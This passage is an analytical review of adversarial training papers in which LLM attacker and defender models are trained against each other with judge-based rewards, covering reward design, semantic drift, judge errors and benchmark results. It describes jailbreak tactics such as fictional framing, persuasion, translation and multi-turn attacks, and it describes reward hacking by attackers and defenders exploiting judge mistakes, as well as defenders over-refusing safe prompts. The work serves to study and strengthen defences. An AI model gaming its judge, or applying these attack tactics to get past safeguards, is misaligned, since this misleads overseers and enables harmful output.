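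On benign prompts, the defender's reward is the intent score multiplied by the detail score. This should catch the non-answers that earn full reward in Self-RedTeam, since a vague reply scores low on both. MAGIC also has fixed rules against two shortcuts. The attacker earns nothing if its prompt's formatting suggests that it answered the harmful request itself, and the defender earns nothing if it switches to a non-Latin script when the request is in English.

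### Normalising each reward separately

Rewards can interfere with each other if the training code adds them before comparing outputs. Suppose one attack scores 0.1 for success and 0.4 for its prompt, and another scores 0 and 0.8. *Learning to Attack and Defend* weights success at 1.0 and the prompt at 0.5, so the totals are 0.3 and 0.4. The second attack ranks higher, although only the first made any progress against the defender.

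The paper uses GDPO, which computes advantages for each reward separately and then adds them. In this two-attack example, the first attack gets +1 for success and −1 for its prompt, for a weighted total of +0.5. The second gets −0.5, so the first attack now has the higher total. Separate normalisation also magnifies noise in any reward that barely varies.

The Microsoft team removed parts of the method one at a time and trained each version three times. The figures are averages plus or minus one standard deviation.

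| Version | Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Harmful responses to HarmBench attacks | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 95.6% ± 1.8 |
| Rewards added before comparison | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 96.8% ± 2.1 |
| Players swap after every step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 96.3% ± 1.0 |
| Attacker starts untrained | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 96.9% ± 1.0 |

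The full method was the safest on average and varied least on WildJailbreak. But the gaps of 9 and 10 points there were smaller than the variation between runs of the weaker versions, so three runs of each version are too few to establish how much each part contributes. How often the players swapped made little difference.

### Stronger attackers and several opponents

When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. The Microsoft team therefore trained the attacker on its own first. MAGIC does the same, using supervised examples, and *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) also begins with imitation before reinforcement learning.

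Too much supervised training can bring the problem back. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links overtraining to less varied outputs, and reports that 85% of groups carried no signal at the worst point of the reinforcement learning that followed. That experiment did not involve attackers, but an attacker that has memorised a few templates could easily write eight similar prompts that all fail.

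A stronger attacker can also make the defender more cautious. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one cut harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%. It also cut compliance with benign WildJailbreak prompts from 95.6% to 88.8%. Before training, compliance was 99.2%.

The paper also reports that its defenders answer more of XSTest's safe prompts than those of Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. That comparison is misleading because the scores for the other two methods come from Paulus and colleagues, in whose tests the untrained model scored 82.4%, while it scored 95.6% in the Microsoft team's tests. With the smaller attacker, the Microsoft team's defender scored the same as its untrained model, and the other two methods stayed within about a point of theirs.

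The attackers' requests also became less varied, and most were framed as part of a thriller or crime novel. An entropy bonus shifted some of them to documentaries and training courses, but it lowered the attack success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. The team concluded that a reward for variety has to compare strategies instead of wording.

An attacker can also get early successes from easier opponents. One earlier method, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker against a weak and a strong model together. According to *PISmith* (2026), this requires more computation and still falls short on difficult benchmarks. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a prompt-injection attacker against a series of increasingly difficult models. Training directly against the paper's strongest targets produced no successes.

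The order of opponents matters because an attacker that beats a very weak model may still fail every time against the next one. So before training, Yin and colleagues test the frozen attacker on each candidate and pick the most robust model it can sometimes beat. The attacker broke one target within ten attempts in 1.4% of test cases when its first opponent was badly chosen, compared with 87.5% when the choice was better. GPT-Red also trains against several defenders, but all at once.

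### What MAGIC's attacker adds

The ablations of *MAGIC* compare four ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender.

| Training | Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7 |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5 |
| Defender learns, attacker frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5 |
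| Both learn, attacker starts without lessons | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2 |

The defender trained on plain prompts looks excellent in three of the four columns, but it refuses half of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. It had never seen such prompts in training, and it apparently learned to treat anything elaborate as dangerous. (The main text describes its training prompts as harmful, while the appendix mentions both harmful and benign ones. The paper's summary table also gives 12.7% in the first column where its full results give 2.4%.)

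With the attacker frozen, the defender handled most disguised benign prompts but refused more of the plain benign prompts in XSTest, and its everyday answers got much worse. MAGIC's designers argue that training drifts toward excessive caution when the attacker doesn't adapt.

Full MAGIC is the most balanced version but the least safe of the four trained defenders on WildJailbreak. The results therefore show that a capable, learning attacker changes the defender's balance between safety and compliance, but not that it improves both. Each row appears to be a single run.

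In MAGIC, starting with a better attacker made the defender less safe and more helpful, whereas in Microsoft's *Learning to Attack and Defend* it made the defender safer on average and left XSTest compliance about the same. The way the two systems handle benign prompts may explain this. MAGIC's attacker also rewrites benign seeds, so a better attacker gives the defender better practice at recognising disguised harmless prompts. In the Microsoft system, benign prompts go straight to the defender, so a better attacker only makes the harmful prompts harder.

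MAGIC did not preserve helpfulness at every model size. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen defender's AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1 to 31.0, and its XSTest compliance fell from 93.6% to 88.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B trained with the full method, the paper reports a 14.7% rate of harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks in its main results but 28.1% in its ablations, and it doesn't explain the difference. This 13.4-point gap is as large as many of the differences between methods.

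### One judge for training and testing

Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards and also graded the Qwen defenders in the main results, so a defender that had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes would also score well on the test. MAGIC also reports tests with GPT-4o as the judge, including one on the same kind of plain harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the share of requests that drew a harmful response from the 7-billion-parameter models.

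| Model | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o found similar rates of harmful responses in the untrained model but very different rates in the trained ones. By Qwen3Guard's labels, MAGIC removed more than 90% of the harmful responses, but by GPT-4o's it removed about half. The MAGIC paper attributes the gap to GPT-4o's finer and stricter 0-to-5 scoring. But an attack counted as successful only if it scored 5, and a stricter judge should also have found more harm in the untrained model.

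Exploiting the training judge would produce this pattern, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Self-RedTeam shows a similar gap and was trained with WildGuard, not Qwen3Guard. Training against any safety classifier may teach a defender to avoid harms that classifiers recognise easily, but not the subtler ones that GPT-4o still catches. The two tests also used different software.

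GPT-4o also judged attacks tailored to each defender. MAGIC cut PAIR's success rate from 44.4% to 25.3% and TAP's from 63.8% to 35.6%. AutoDAN-turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, still succeeded 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%. In a separate test with attacks spread over several messages, at least one of ten strategies worked on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training.

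## CHASE: multiplying success by faithfulness to stop semantic drift

MAGIC instructs its attacker to stay on topic but does not reward it for doing so. CHASE, by Markasserithodi and colleagues, builds faithfulness into the attacker's reward. It multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for obtaining what the seed prompt asked for, so a rewrite that scores well on only one earns little.

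The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, writes eight versions of each harmful seed, and an untrained Llama 3.1 8B model answers them. The attacker receives no sample jailbreaks or list of tactics, only instructions to keep the seed's intent and leave out answers and step-by-step details.

### Why multiply?

The *bypass score* is 0 if the defender refuses. Otherwise it is the average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for how specific the reply is and one for how convincing it is. The *intent score*, also between 0 and 1, comes from a judge that compares the reply with the seed. A drifted rewrite can draw a full answer to a much milder question, while a faithful one draws a partial answer to the real question.

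| Rewrite | Bypass score | Intent score | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Faithful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An attacker rewarded with the average learns to drift, and an attacker rewarded with the product learns to stay faithful.

A designer could keep the average but give the bypass score less weight. With weight w on bypass and 1 − w on intent, the drifted rewrite earns 0.1 + 0.9w and the faithful one always earns 0.5, so the faithful one earns more if w is below 0.44. But if the judge scores the intent of the rewrite instead of the reply, the attacker can copy the seed word for word. The copy scores 1 for intent but 0 for bypass, because the defender refuses it, so it earns 1 − w, which is more than 0.5 whenever w is below 0.5. No choice of w makes the faithful rewrite the best of the three, but multiplying the two scores does, because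 the copy then earns 0.

The product is less reliable when the drift is small. Markasserithodi and colleagues had people rate replies from 0 to 5, with a 2 for a reply that is on the right subject but evades the request. If the judge follows the same scale, such a reply has an intent score of 0.4. A drifted rewrite with a bypass score of 1.0 then earns 0.4, more than the faithful rewrite's 0.25. The product therefore discourages changing the subject more than asking for a milder version of the same thing.

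The product also gives GRPO nothing to learn from when the defender refuses all eight rewrites, because they all earn 0, as with MAGIC's attacker. Near misses earn little too. When the bypass score is 0.1, raising the intent score from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.06 to the product but 0.3 to the average. *Learning to Attack and Defend* partly avoids this problem by scoring the attacker's prompt separately, so a refused attack can still earn something for being faithful.

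### Nobody tested the sum

Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the product removes shortcuts "seen in additive baselines", but they did not train an attacker with an additive reward. Their only ablation changes the attacks used to train the defender. The ablation in *Learning to Attack and Defend* does not test this claim either, because it replaces separate normalisation of the rewards with a weighted sum of rewards that are each still a product.

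The best evidence that averaging fails comes from Beutel and colleagues. Their attackers could earn half of their reward without meeting their specific goals, and they mostly ignored those goals. The experiments did not test multiplying the reward terms instead.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, tested what happens without an intent score. Their attacker plans a whole conversation of up to seven messages in advance, and a judge scores the final reply. The reward is

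alignment × (risk + detail) / 2

where alignment measures how well the reply matches the original harmful request, and all three scores run from 0 to 1. They trained two more attackers with simpler rewards and tested all three against three target models.

| Attacker's reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 67.5% of attacks succeeded |
| Without the alignment score | 50.4% succeeded, and refusals became rarer |
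| Only for avoiding stock refusal phrases | No refusals and no successes |

The last attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The middle one still succeeded half the time, probably because the risk score still rewarded harmful replies. These results support including intent in the reward, but Feng and colleagues did not compare multiplying the reward by intent with adding intent to it.

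Attackers can drift from the original request even without training. ActorAttack, an existing method that builds a conversation around people connected to the harmful topic, avoided refusal phrases in 88.3% of its attempts on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A stricter judge rated only 6.5% of the attempts as obtaining what the original request asked for. One attack meant to get a tutorial on identity theft ended with a question about a famous con man's influence on modern security.

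Drift is one example of a broader problem with automated attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a trained attacker that earned a high score through repetition. This exploited a known bias of language models and revealed little about how strong the defence was.

### Where to look for drift

A training system can check for drift by examining the rewrite's category, its text, or the reply to it, but each check can miss some drift.

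| What the check compares with the seed | Used in | What it can wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite's harmful or benign label | Self-RedTeam | A rewrite that asks for a different harmful thing |
| The rewrite's text | AdvGame | A faithful rewrite that draws a useless reply |
| The defender's reply | CHASE, SEMA | A reply that repeats harmful content from the attacker's own prompt |

If a seed asks for a program that deletes government files and Liu and colleagues' attacker asks for a threatening letter instead, the attacker would still earn the full faithfulness reward, because both requests are harmful. When they trained their attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever the seed, and on harmful seeds those requests could pass the same check. This kind of drift doesn't teach the defender anything false, since refusing the threatening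 letter is correct, but the defender practises on a narrower range of harms than the seeds contain.

A judge that reads both texts, such as the faithfulness gate of Paulus and colleagues, should catch the threatening letter. It is less useful when the seed is a question about how to open a lock and the rewrite is a request for a scene in which a burglar explains how to do it. The rewrite passes because it still contains the original request, but the defender may write a scene with no technique in it. AdvGame relies on its compliance judge to detect that. The gate also has to read the attacker's text, which Paulus and colleagues hid from their other judges to prevent manipulation.

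A judge that compares the reply with the seed would give the moody scene a low score. But the attacker could put the harmful content in its own prompt and ask the defender to translate it, and the reply would match the seed even though the defender had supplied nothing new. CHASE relies on the attacker's instructions to prevent this, while *GPT-Red* describes a filter that rejects such attacks.

Because the judge scores the defender's reply, a low intent score can mean either that the attacker asked for something milder or that the defender deflected a faithful request. The attacker deserves little reward in both cases, but researchers can't use the score alone to measure how often the attacker drifted.

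This check also fails on benign seeds, where the attacker tries to provoke an unnecessary refusal, because the refusal looks the same whether the rewrite stayed harmless or turned harmful. CHASE avoids this problem because it has no benign seeds. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame do have them, so they need to examine the rewrite.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* combines two of the checks by having its judge score both the attacker's prompt and the defender's reply for faithfulness. This would catch both the threatening letter and the moody scene.

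### Agreement between the judge and people

CHASE's protection against drift depends on its intent judge. Markasserithodi and colleagues validated the judge on 100 prompt-reply pairs, for which three of the paper's authors rated how fully each reply met the request. The judge's scores correlated at 0.841 with the average human rating, with a mean absolute error of 0.169. That error must be on a 0-to-1 scale, because an average error of 0.169 points on the 0-to-5 scale would imply a correlation much closer to 1.

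An error of this size can change which rewrite wins. If the judge overrates the drifted rewrite's intent by 0.169, that rewrite's product rises from 0.10 to 0.27, above the faithful rewrite's 0.25.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.467, 0.484 and 0.702 for the three pairs of raters. Markasserithodi and colleagues partly blame the small sample for the disagreement, but a small sample makes an estimate less precise without making it systematically lower. A better defence is that ordinary kappa treats scores of 1 and 2 as a complete disagreement, just like scores of 0 and 5.

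The sample may also have been too easy. It contained ordinary prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of unsafe requests, paired with model replies, human-written replies and artificial jailbreaks. Any judge should score a flat refusal near 0 and a full set of instructions near 1, and such cases raise the correlation. The judge's hardest task in training is assessing a plausible answer to a slightly altered request, but the sample included none of the attacker's rewrites.

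### Training the defender to refuse

Markasserithodi and colleagues collected about 800 rewrites that had succeeded against the untrained model and added about 800 plain harmful requests. They first trained the defender on these with GRPO, giving 0 for complying. The reward for refusing was

0.55 + 0.45 × (0.7 × refusal quality + 0.3 × constructive redirection)

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A well-reasoned refusal that offers no alternative earns up to 0.865, and one that also points the user to something safe and useful can earn 1. Without the floor of 0.55, a poor refusal would earn almost the same as a harmful answer, and the defender would have little reason to prefer it.

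The defender refused none of the rewrites before this stage and only 48% after it. The untrained model complied with them almost every time, so most groups of replies contained no refusal for GRPO to reinforce. If it refused 2% of the time, only about 11% of groups of six replies would contain one.

Markasserithodi and colleagues say that the plain requests gave almost no signal either, because the model nearly always refused them. That does not follow, because their reward gives refusals anything from 0.55 to 1, and GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. Much of the training signal may therefore have gone into how the defender worded its refusals of plain requests it could already recognise as harmful.

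CHASE left out benign prompts partly because the defender already answered them well, so training on them with GRPO would have changed it little. That is true at the start of training, but if the defender later began refusing some benign prompts, the groups of responses sampled for those prompts would contain both answers and refusals, and training would correct the refusals.

The second stage made refusals more consistent through supervised learning. The researchers sampled several replies to each rewrite at a high temperature and trained the defender to imitate the best refusal. When no sample was a refusal, a language model wrote one. The researchers did not test supervised training without the GRPO stage, so it is unclear how much GRPO contributed.

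The supervised data also included refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to everyday instructions from Alpaca. Markasserithodi and colleagues say the three parts of the data are equal in size, but they also give the ratio of harmful to benign examples as 1 to 1. These cannot both be right, because with three equal parts, two thirds of the examples would be refusals.

### A 43% fall in harm

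The main test used StrongREJECT, which scores a refusal as 0 and rates other replies up to 1 by how convincing and specific their harmful content is. The researchers attacked the defender with five methods they had not used to train it: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation. AutoDAN evolves prompts by repeated mutation, PAP applies persuasion techniques, and translation puts requests into languages with little training data.

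The CHASE paper trained a second defender on attacks from PAIR instead of CHASE's attacker. The table averages the results on two sets of 100 harmful requests, one from BeaverTails and one from JailbreakBench.

| Attack | Untrained model | Defender trained on CHASE's attacks | Defender trained on PAIR's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
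| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

CHASE's defender cut the average score by 43.2%, compared with 28.6% for the defender trained on PAIR's attacks. The PAIR-trained defender learned to resist PAIR but little else. Training on CHASE's attacks gave broader protection, though less against PAIR itself. This is good evidence that the source of the attacks matters, but it does not show that the product reward made CHASE's attacks better, because PAIR differs from CHASE's attacker in many other ways.

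The test may also overlap with the training data. The 1,000 training prompts come from BeaverTails according to one appendix, but from both BeaverTails and JailbreakBench according to another. If the second description is right, the defender may have trained on rewrites of some of the test requests.

A StrongREJECT score can fall because the defender refuses more often or because its harmful answers get weaker. Against PAIR on JailbreakBench, the defender refused 11% of attacks both before and after training, yet the score fell from 0.705 to 0.565. Across all five attacks, the extra refusals would have lowered the average score only from 0.479 to about 0.34 if the remaining answers had stayed as harmful as before. The other third of the improvement came from weaker answers. Some of these may have been deliberately cautious, but the defender may also have become less capable.

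### The cost

The defender still answered everyday Alpaca prompts, but it refused many safe XSTest prompts and lost almost 2 points on MT-Bench. The largest MT-Bench losses were in mathematics, science and the humanities, while coding and information extraction were mostly unaffected.

On XSTest, the defender refused 139 safe prompts. Refusal rates were highest in the two categories about fictional characters, games and stories, but these accounted for only 44 of the refusals. The defender also refused 76% of prompts with figurative language and 56% of prompts containing a word with both a harmful and a harmless meaning.

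One possible cause is drift, because CHASE trains the defender to refuse every rewrite it collects. If the attacker drifted to a harmless question, probably one framed as fiction, and the intent judge missed the change, the defender would learn to refuse it. Self-RedTeam avoids this by scoring the defender according to the rewritten prompt's label, and AdvGame avoids it by discarding unfaithful rewrites. Markasserithodi and colleagues do not report how many of the collected rewrites were still harmful, so the size of this effect is unknown.

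The lack of benign prompts is another likely cause. The defenders in *Learning to Attack and Defend* trained on equal shares of harmful and benign requests and answered 93.6% to 95.6% of XSTest's safe prompts. However, those defenders were Qwen models, which refuse less readily than Llama models.

### More rounds, weaker attacks

Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the cycle twice, each time training the attacker against the latest defender. The defender's average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.162 and then 0.115, which is 76.0% below the untrained model's score. They do not report helpfulness for the later rounds, although the first round had already made the defender refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts.

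On BeaverTails, the attacker avoided refusal in 52% of its attacks in the first round and 82% in the third, but its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.487 to 0.128. Dividing the score by the share of attacks that avoided refusal gives an average of 0.94 per unrefused reply in the first round and only 0.16 in the third.

Markasserithodi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the product reward was working, since the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping the original intent. But the numbers would look the same if the attacker had drifted toward milder questions or the defender had learned to give non-answers. A vague reply earns only a small product reward, but that is enough to reinforce the rewrite that drew it if the other seven attacks in the GRPO group draw refusals.

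## ARES and the weaknesses of the judge

The other attacker-defender systems depend on their judges as much as CHASE does. A judge that is right about nearly everything a model writes before training can be wrong about most of what it writes afterwards. *ARES* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) looks for the judge's mistakes and corrects them before training the defender.

### Why training finds the mistakes

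Developers usually check a judge on a sample of ordinary outputs, but training changes which outputs are common. Suppose 99.9% of an attacker's prompts are normal attempts, each with a 10% chance of getting a harmful reply, and the judge scores the replies correctly. The other 0.1% ask for lists of safety warnings. The defender's replies to these are harmless, but the judge marks 90% of them as harmful because they are full of alarming words.

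A batch of 1,000 prompts contains about one of these flawed requests. It usually earns a high reward, so the next batch contains more of them. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flawed request by exp(0.8/β), where 0.8 is its reward advantage. At β = 0.1, this factor is about 2,980.

| | Before training | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that exploit the mistake | 0.1% | 75% |
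| Attack success rate, according to the judge | 10.1% | 70% |
| Attacks that really drew a harmful reply | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Replies the judge scores correctly | 99.9% | 33% |

The attacker appears seven times as successful but is actually a quarter as successful. The flawed type would make up only 5% of prompts at β = 0.2, but more than 99.9% at β = 0.05.

A stronger defender makes the mistake more attractive to the attacker. If normal attempts succeed 1% of the time instead of 10%, the flawed type's share at β = 0.1 rises from 75% to 88%. The defender then loses reward for answering harmless requests, and the simplest way to avoid this is to refuse them.

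### False alarms and misses

A false alarm, in which the judge marks a harmless reply as harmful, favours the attacker, while a missed harmful reply favours the defender.

| Judge's error | What the attacker learns | What the defender learns | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | To repeat the prompts that cause it | To refuse harmless requests of that kind | Too high |
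| Miss | To abandon the prompts that lead to it | To keep giving harmful replies in that form | Too low |

The judge's false alarms are easier to notice than its misses, because anyone who reads the highest-scoring attacks will find harmless replies among them. When the judge misses a harmful reply, the defender gets full reward and the attacker gets none for eliciting it, so the reward doesn't push either model to change. This is a degenerate equilibrium that would look like success in the training logs.

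In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) describe false alarms from a detector used to reward an attacker for drawing malware from a chatbot. The detector came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. Whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why, so the detector checked only whether the reply contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for security-related scripts, which chatbots readily answered with ordinary code. The detector also failed to recognise some Python code and had no rule for PowerShell.

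Counting every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack builds false alarms into the measure. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) called the resulting successes "empty jailbreaks" in the paper that introduced StrongREJECT. Their scoring rule is

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rambling reply rated 2 for both scores 0.25, while a yes-or-no measure would give it 1. They found that earlier measures greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human ratings. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals also tended to make the model less capable. CHASE's bypass score follows the StrongREJECT rule.

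Judges can miss harmful replies because of style alone. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges on the same harmful content in different styles. Changing the style raised the share of harmful replies that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points. When deliberately attacked, some judges missed every harmful reply.

A shift of that size could be mistaken for a safety improvement. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. If 30% of attacks really succeed, the measured attack success rate is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 27.5%. If training changes only the defender's style and the judge now misses 44%, the measured rate falls to 20.3%, although the defender is as harmful as before.

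### How ARES finds shared failures

Many developers take their reward from a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score replies. ARES, developed at Stony Brook University and Amazon, searches for prompts on which the defender gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores harmful replies highly. If the reward model gives a harmful reply 8 points and a refusal 3, training reinforces the harmful reply, so training on more of these prompts makes the defender worse.

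The attacks come from a "Safety Mentor", an 8-billion-parameter model with its refusal behaviour removed. The mentor builds each prompt from a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic. ARES changes these components but does not train the mentor. For each prompt, the mentor also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. A separate classifier discards prompts that are not harmful.

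The defender then answers the prompt, and a language-model judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). The reward model separately scores the mentor's two prepared replies, which can expose the reward model's mistakes even on prompts the defender handles well. ARES sorts the failures into three types.

| Type | Defender | Reward model | What the failure helps repair |
|---|---|---|---|
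| A | Answers safely | Scores a harmful reply highly | Reward model |
| B | Answers harmfully | Gives the harm a low score | Defender |
| C | Answers harmfully | Scores the harm highly | Both |

The search starts with 500 rounds of uniform sampling and then favours ingredients that have worked. After a success, the sampling weight w of each ingredient involved becomes

w × (1 + 0.2 × judge score / 5 + 0.2 × reward-model score / 40)

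where the last fraction cannot exceed 1 and the new weight cannot exceed 0.15. A reply with the maximum judge score raises the weight by 20% if the reward model gives it nothing, and by 40% if the reward model scores it 40 or more. The formula therefore steers the search toward type C. The cap prevents one ingredient from taking over. Without it, four of the strongest successes would take a weight from 0.05 to about 0.19, ignoring the rescaling that keeps the weights adding up to 1. Liang and colleagues also tried a coefficient of 0.3 in place of 0.2, which made the search more likely to collapse onto a few ingredients even with the cap.

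This procedure relies on the language-model judge being right. When a reply gets a high harm score from the judge and a high score from the reward model, the reward model may have missed real harm, or the judge may have wrongly flagged a good reply. ARES would classify both cases as type C, and in the second case the repair would train the reward model to penalize a harmless answer.

### Repairing the reward model first

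The repair has two steps. Liang and colleagues first train the reward model to prefer the safe reply over the harmful one on type A and C failures. They then train the defender with the corrected reward model on the prompts from type B and C failures. Both steps also use ordinary helpfulness data and FalseReject, a dataset meant to reduce over-refusal.

The ARES experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 defender and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. Finding 4,000 failures took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the repair took another four hours. The comparison model went through the same two steps with 10,800 preference pairs from an existing safety dataset. The safety rows in the table give the share of replies that the judge scored 0.

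| Measure | Helpfulness training only | Existing safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe replies, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe replies, PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 52.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |

The search mattered as well as the repair. When Liang and colleagues sampled the ingredients uniformly throughout, only 88% of replies on HarmBench were safe. Leaving out FalseReject, the over-refusal data, raised the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 10% to 19%.

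ARES tested the reward model itself on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies. After the repair, its accuracy on prompts that a model should not answer rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. On XSTest, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 100% on unsafe prompts but fell from 95.2% to 93.4% on safe ones. The repair removed many misses and added a few false alarms, as expected from training data that was mostly examples of harm the reward model had missed. The reward model's scores on chat and reasoning barely changed.

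No experiment removes only the reward-model repair, but one comparison comes close. A defender trained on 3,000 ARES prompts with the original reward model gave safe replies on 86% of HarmBench, while the full method reached 91% with only 2,000 samples. This suggests that the corrected reward model helped, and that the extra data in the full run does not explain the whole gain. Even with the original reward model, ARES prompts worked better than prompts from three earlier attack generators, which led to 81% to 83% safe replies and more refusals of safe XSTest prompts.

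### The judge that ARES does not repair

ARES corrects the reward model using the verdicts of its language-model judge, so the judge's errors can carry over to the reward model. Liang and colleagues argue that there is no circular dependency because the defender never trains directly against the judge. This does offer protection, since the defender gets no reward for finding replies that fool the judge. But the judge decides which failures enter the repair data, and the same judge prompt measures the finished defender's safety, so a harm that the judge misses would be absent from both the repair data and the safety results.

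ARES checked its judge on 100 prompts and replies from the search. Three security researchers agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, and a second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. But these replies came from the defender before its repair. As in the safety-warnings example, the judge may be less accurate on the outputs that training produces. Checking its verdicts on a sample of the repaired defender's replies would have tested this.

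The judge's scale also defines "safe" narrowly. The defender scores 0 only if it refuses completely, and a vague, partial response scores 1, which counts as unsafe. In the human check, every reply that scored 0 was an explicit refusal. The safety rows in the table are therefore close to refusal rates on harmful prompts. A defender that learned to give safe partial answers, as OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages, could look worse on this measure than one that refused curtly.

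When Liang and colleagues ran the search again on the repaired defender, the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They say the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and that removing them would cause over-refusal. The second search is a weaker test than the drop suggests because it used the same kinds of ingredients as the first. Liang and colleagues also say the method does not cover attacks spread over several messages or the token strings that GCG produces.

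### Stronger guards and written rubrics

Replacing the judge with a better one is simpler than repairing it. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with WildGuard as the judge and another with the newer Qwen3Guard. They scored both versions with WildGuard and averaged the results over three runs.

| Measure | Trained with WildGuard | Trained with Qwen3Guard |
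|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to WildJailbreak attacks | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| Harmful responses to HarmBench attacks | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| AlpacaEval score | 34.9 | 33.8 |

Qwen3Guard improved eight of the paper's eleven safety and compliance measures. Only the two that measure compliance with benign prompts got worse, so the newer guard may have made the defender slightly more cautious as well as safer.

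Liu and colleagues use this experiment as evidence that their gains do not depend on the training judge. If the defender had only learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, WildGuard should not have scored it as safer. They also point to results from other judges. With WildGuard scoring, Self-RedTeam training cut the success of HarmBench's ready-made attacks on this model by 42%. With HarmBench's own classifier scoring, it cut the success of AutoDAN and of attacks tailored to the model by PAIR by 39% each. These figures are close enough to make exploitation of a single judge unlikely.

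Neither check rules out blind spots that several safety classifiers share, and MAGIC's test with GPT-4o suggested that these exist. Liu and colleagues' third argument is that benchmarks such as XSTest come with their own labels. This does not rule out shared blind spots either, because the labels specify which prompts a model should refuse, and a judge still has to decide whether it did.

Padmakumar and colleagues used a separate rubric for each goal. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model turned a description of the goal into five yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, and a judge model used them to decide whether an attack had worked. The attacker earned 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output without a usable attack. When trained on 15 goals at once, the attacker made more specific requests, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. They attribute this to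 the varied instructions and rubrics. The earlier attackers had trained on one goal at a time and with detector rewards, so the experiments do not show how much the rubrics contributed.

They then tested the attacker on goals it had not trained on and scored those attacks with garak's detectors, which they had not used in this training.

| Test | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
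| Training goals, scored by rubric | 33.9% | 85% |
| New goals, scored by detector | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain was 51 points on the first test and 8.5 on the second. Part of the difference must come from the unfamiliar goals, and part may come from rubric scores that overstate success. The detectors also understated success on some new goals, where every attacker scored zero because the generated instructions had changed the goal into something the detector did not look for.

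A *held-out judge*, one not used in training, can reveal that a model is exploiting the training judge but cannot prevent it. It is most useful when developers apply it throughout a run, because they have reason to stop if the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls. If they use it to choose among many runs, they also select for its mistakes, though much more weakly than training would.

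### Paying an opponent to criticise the answer

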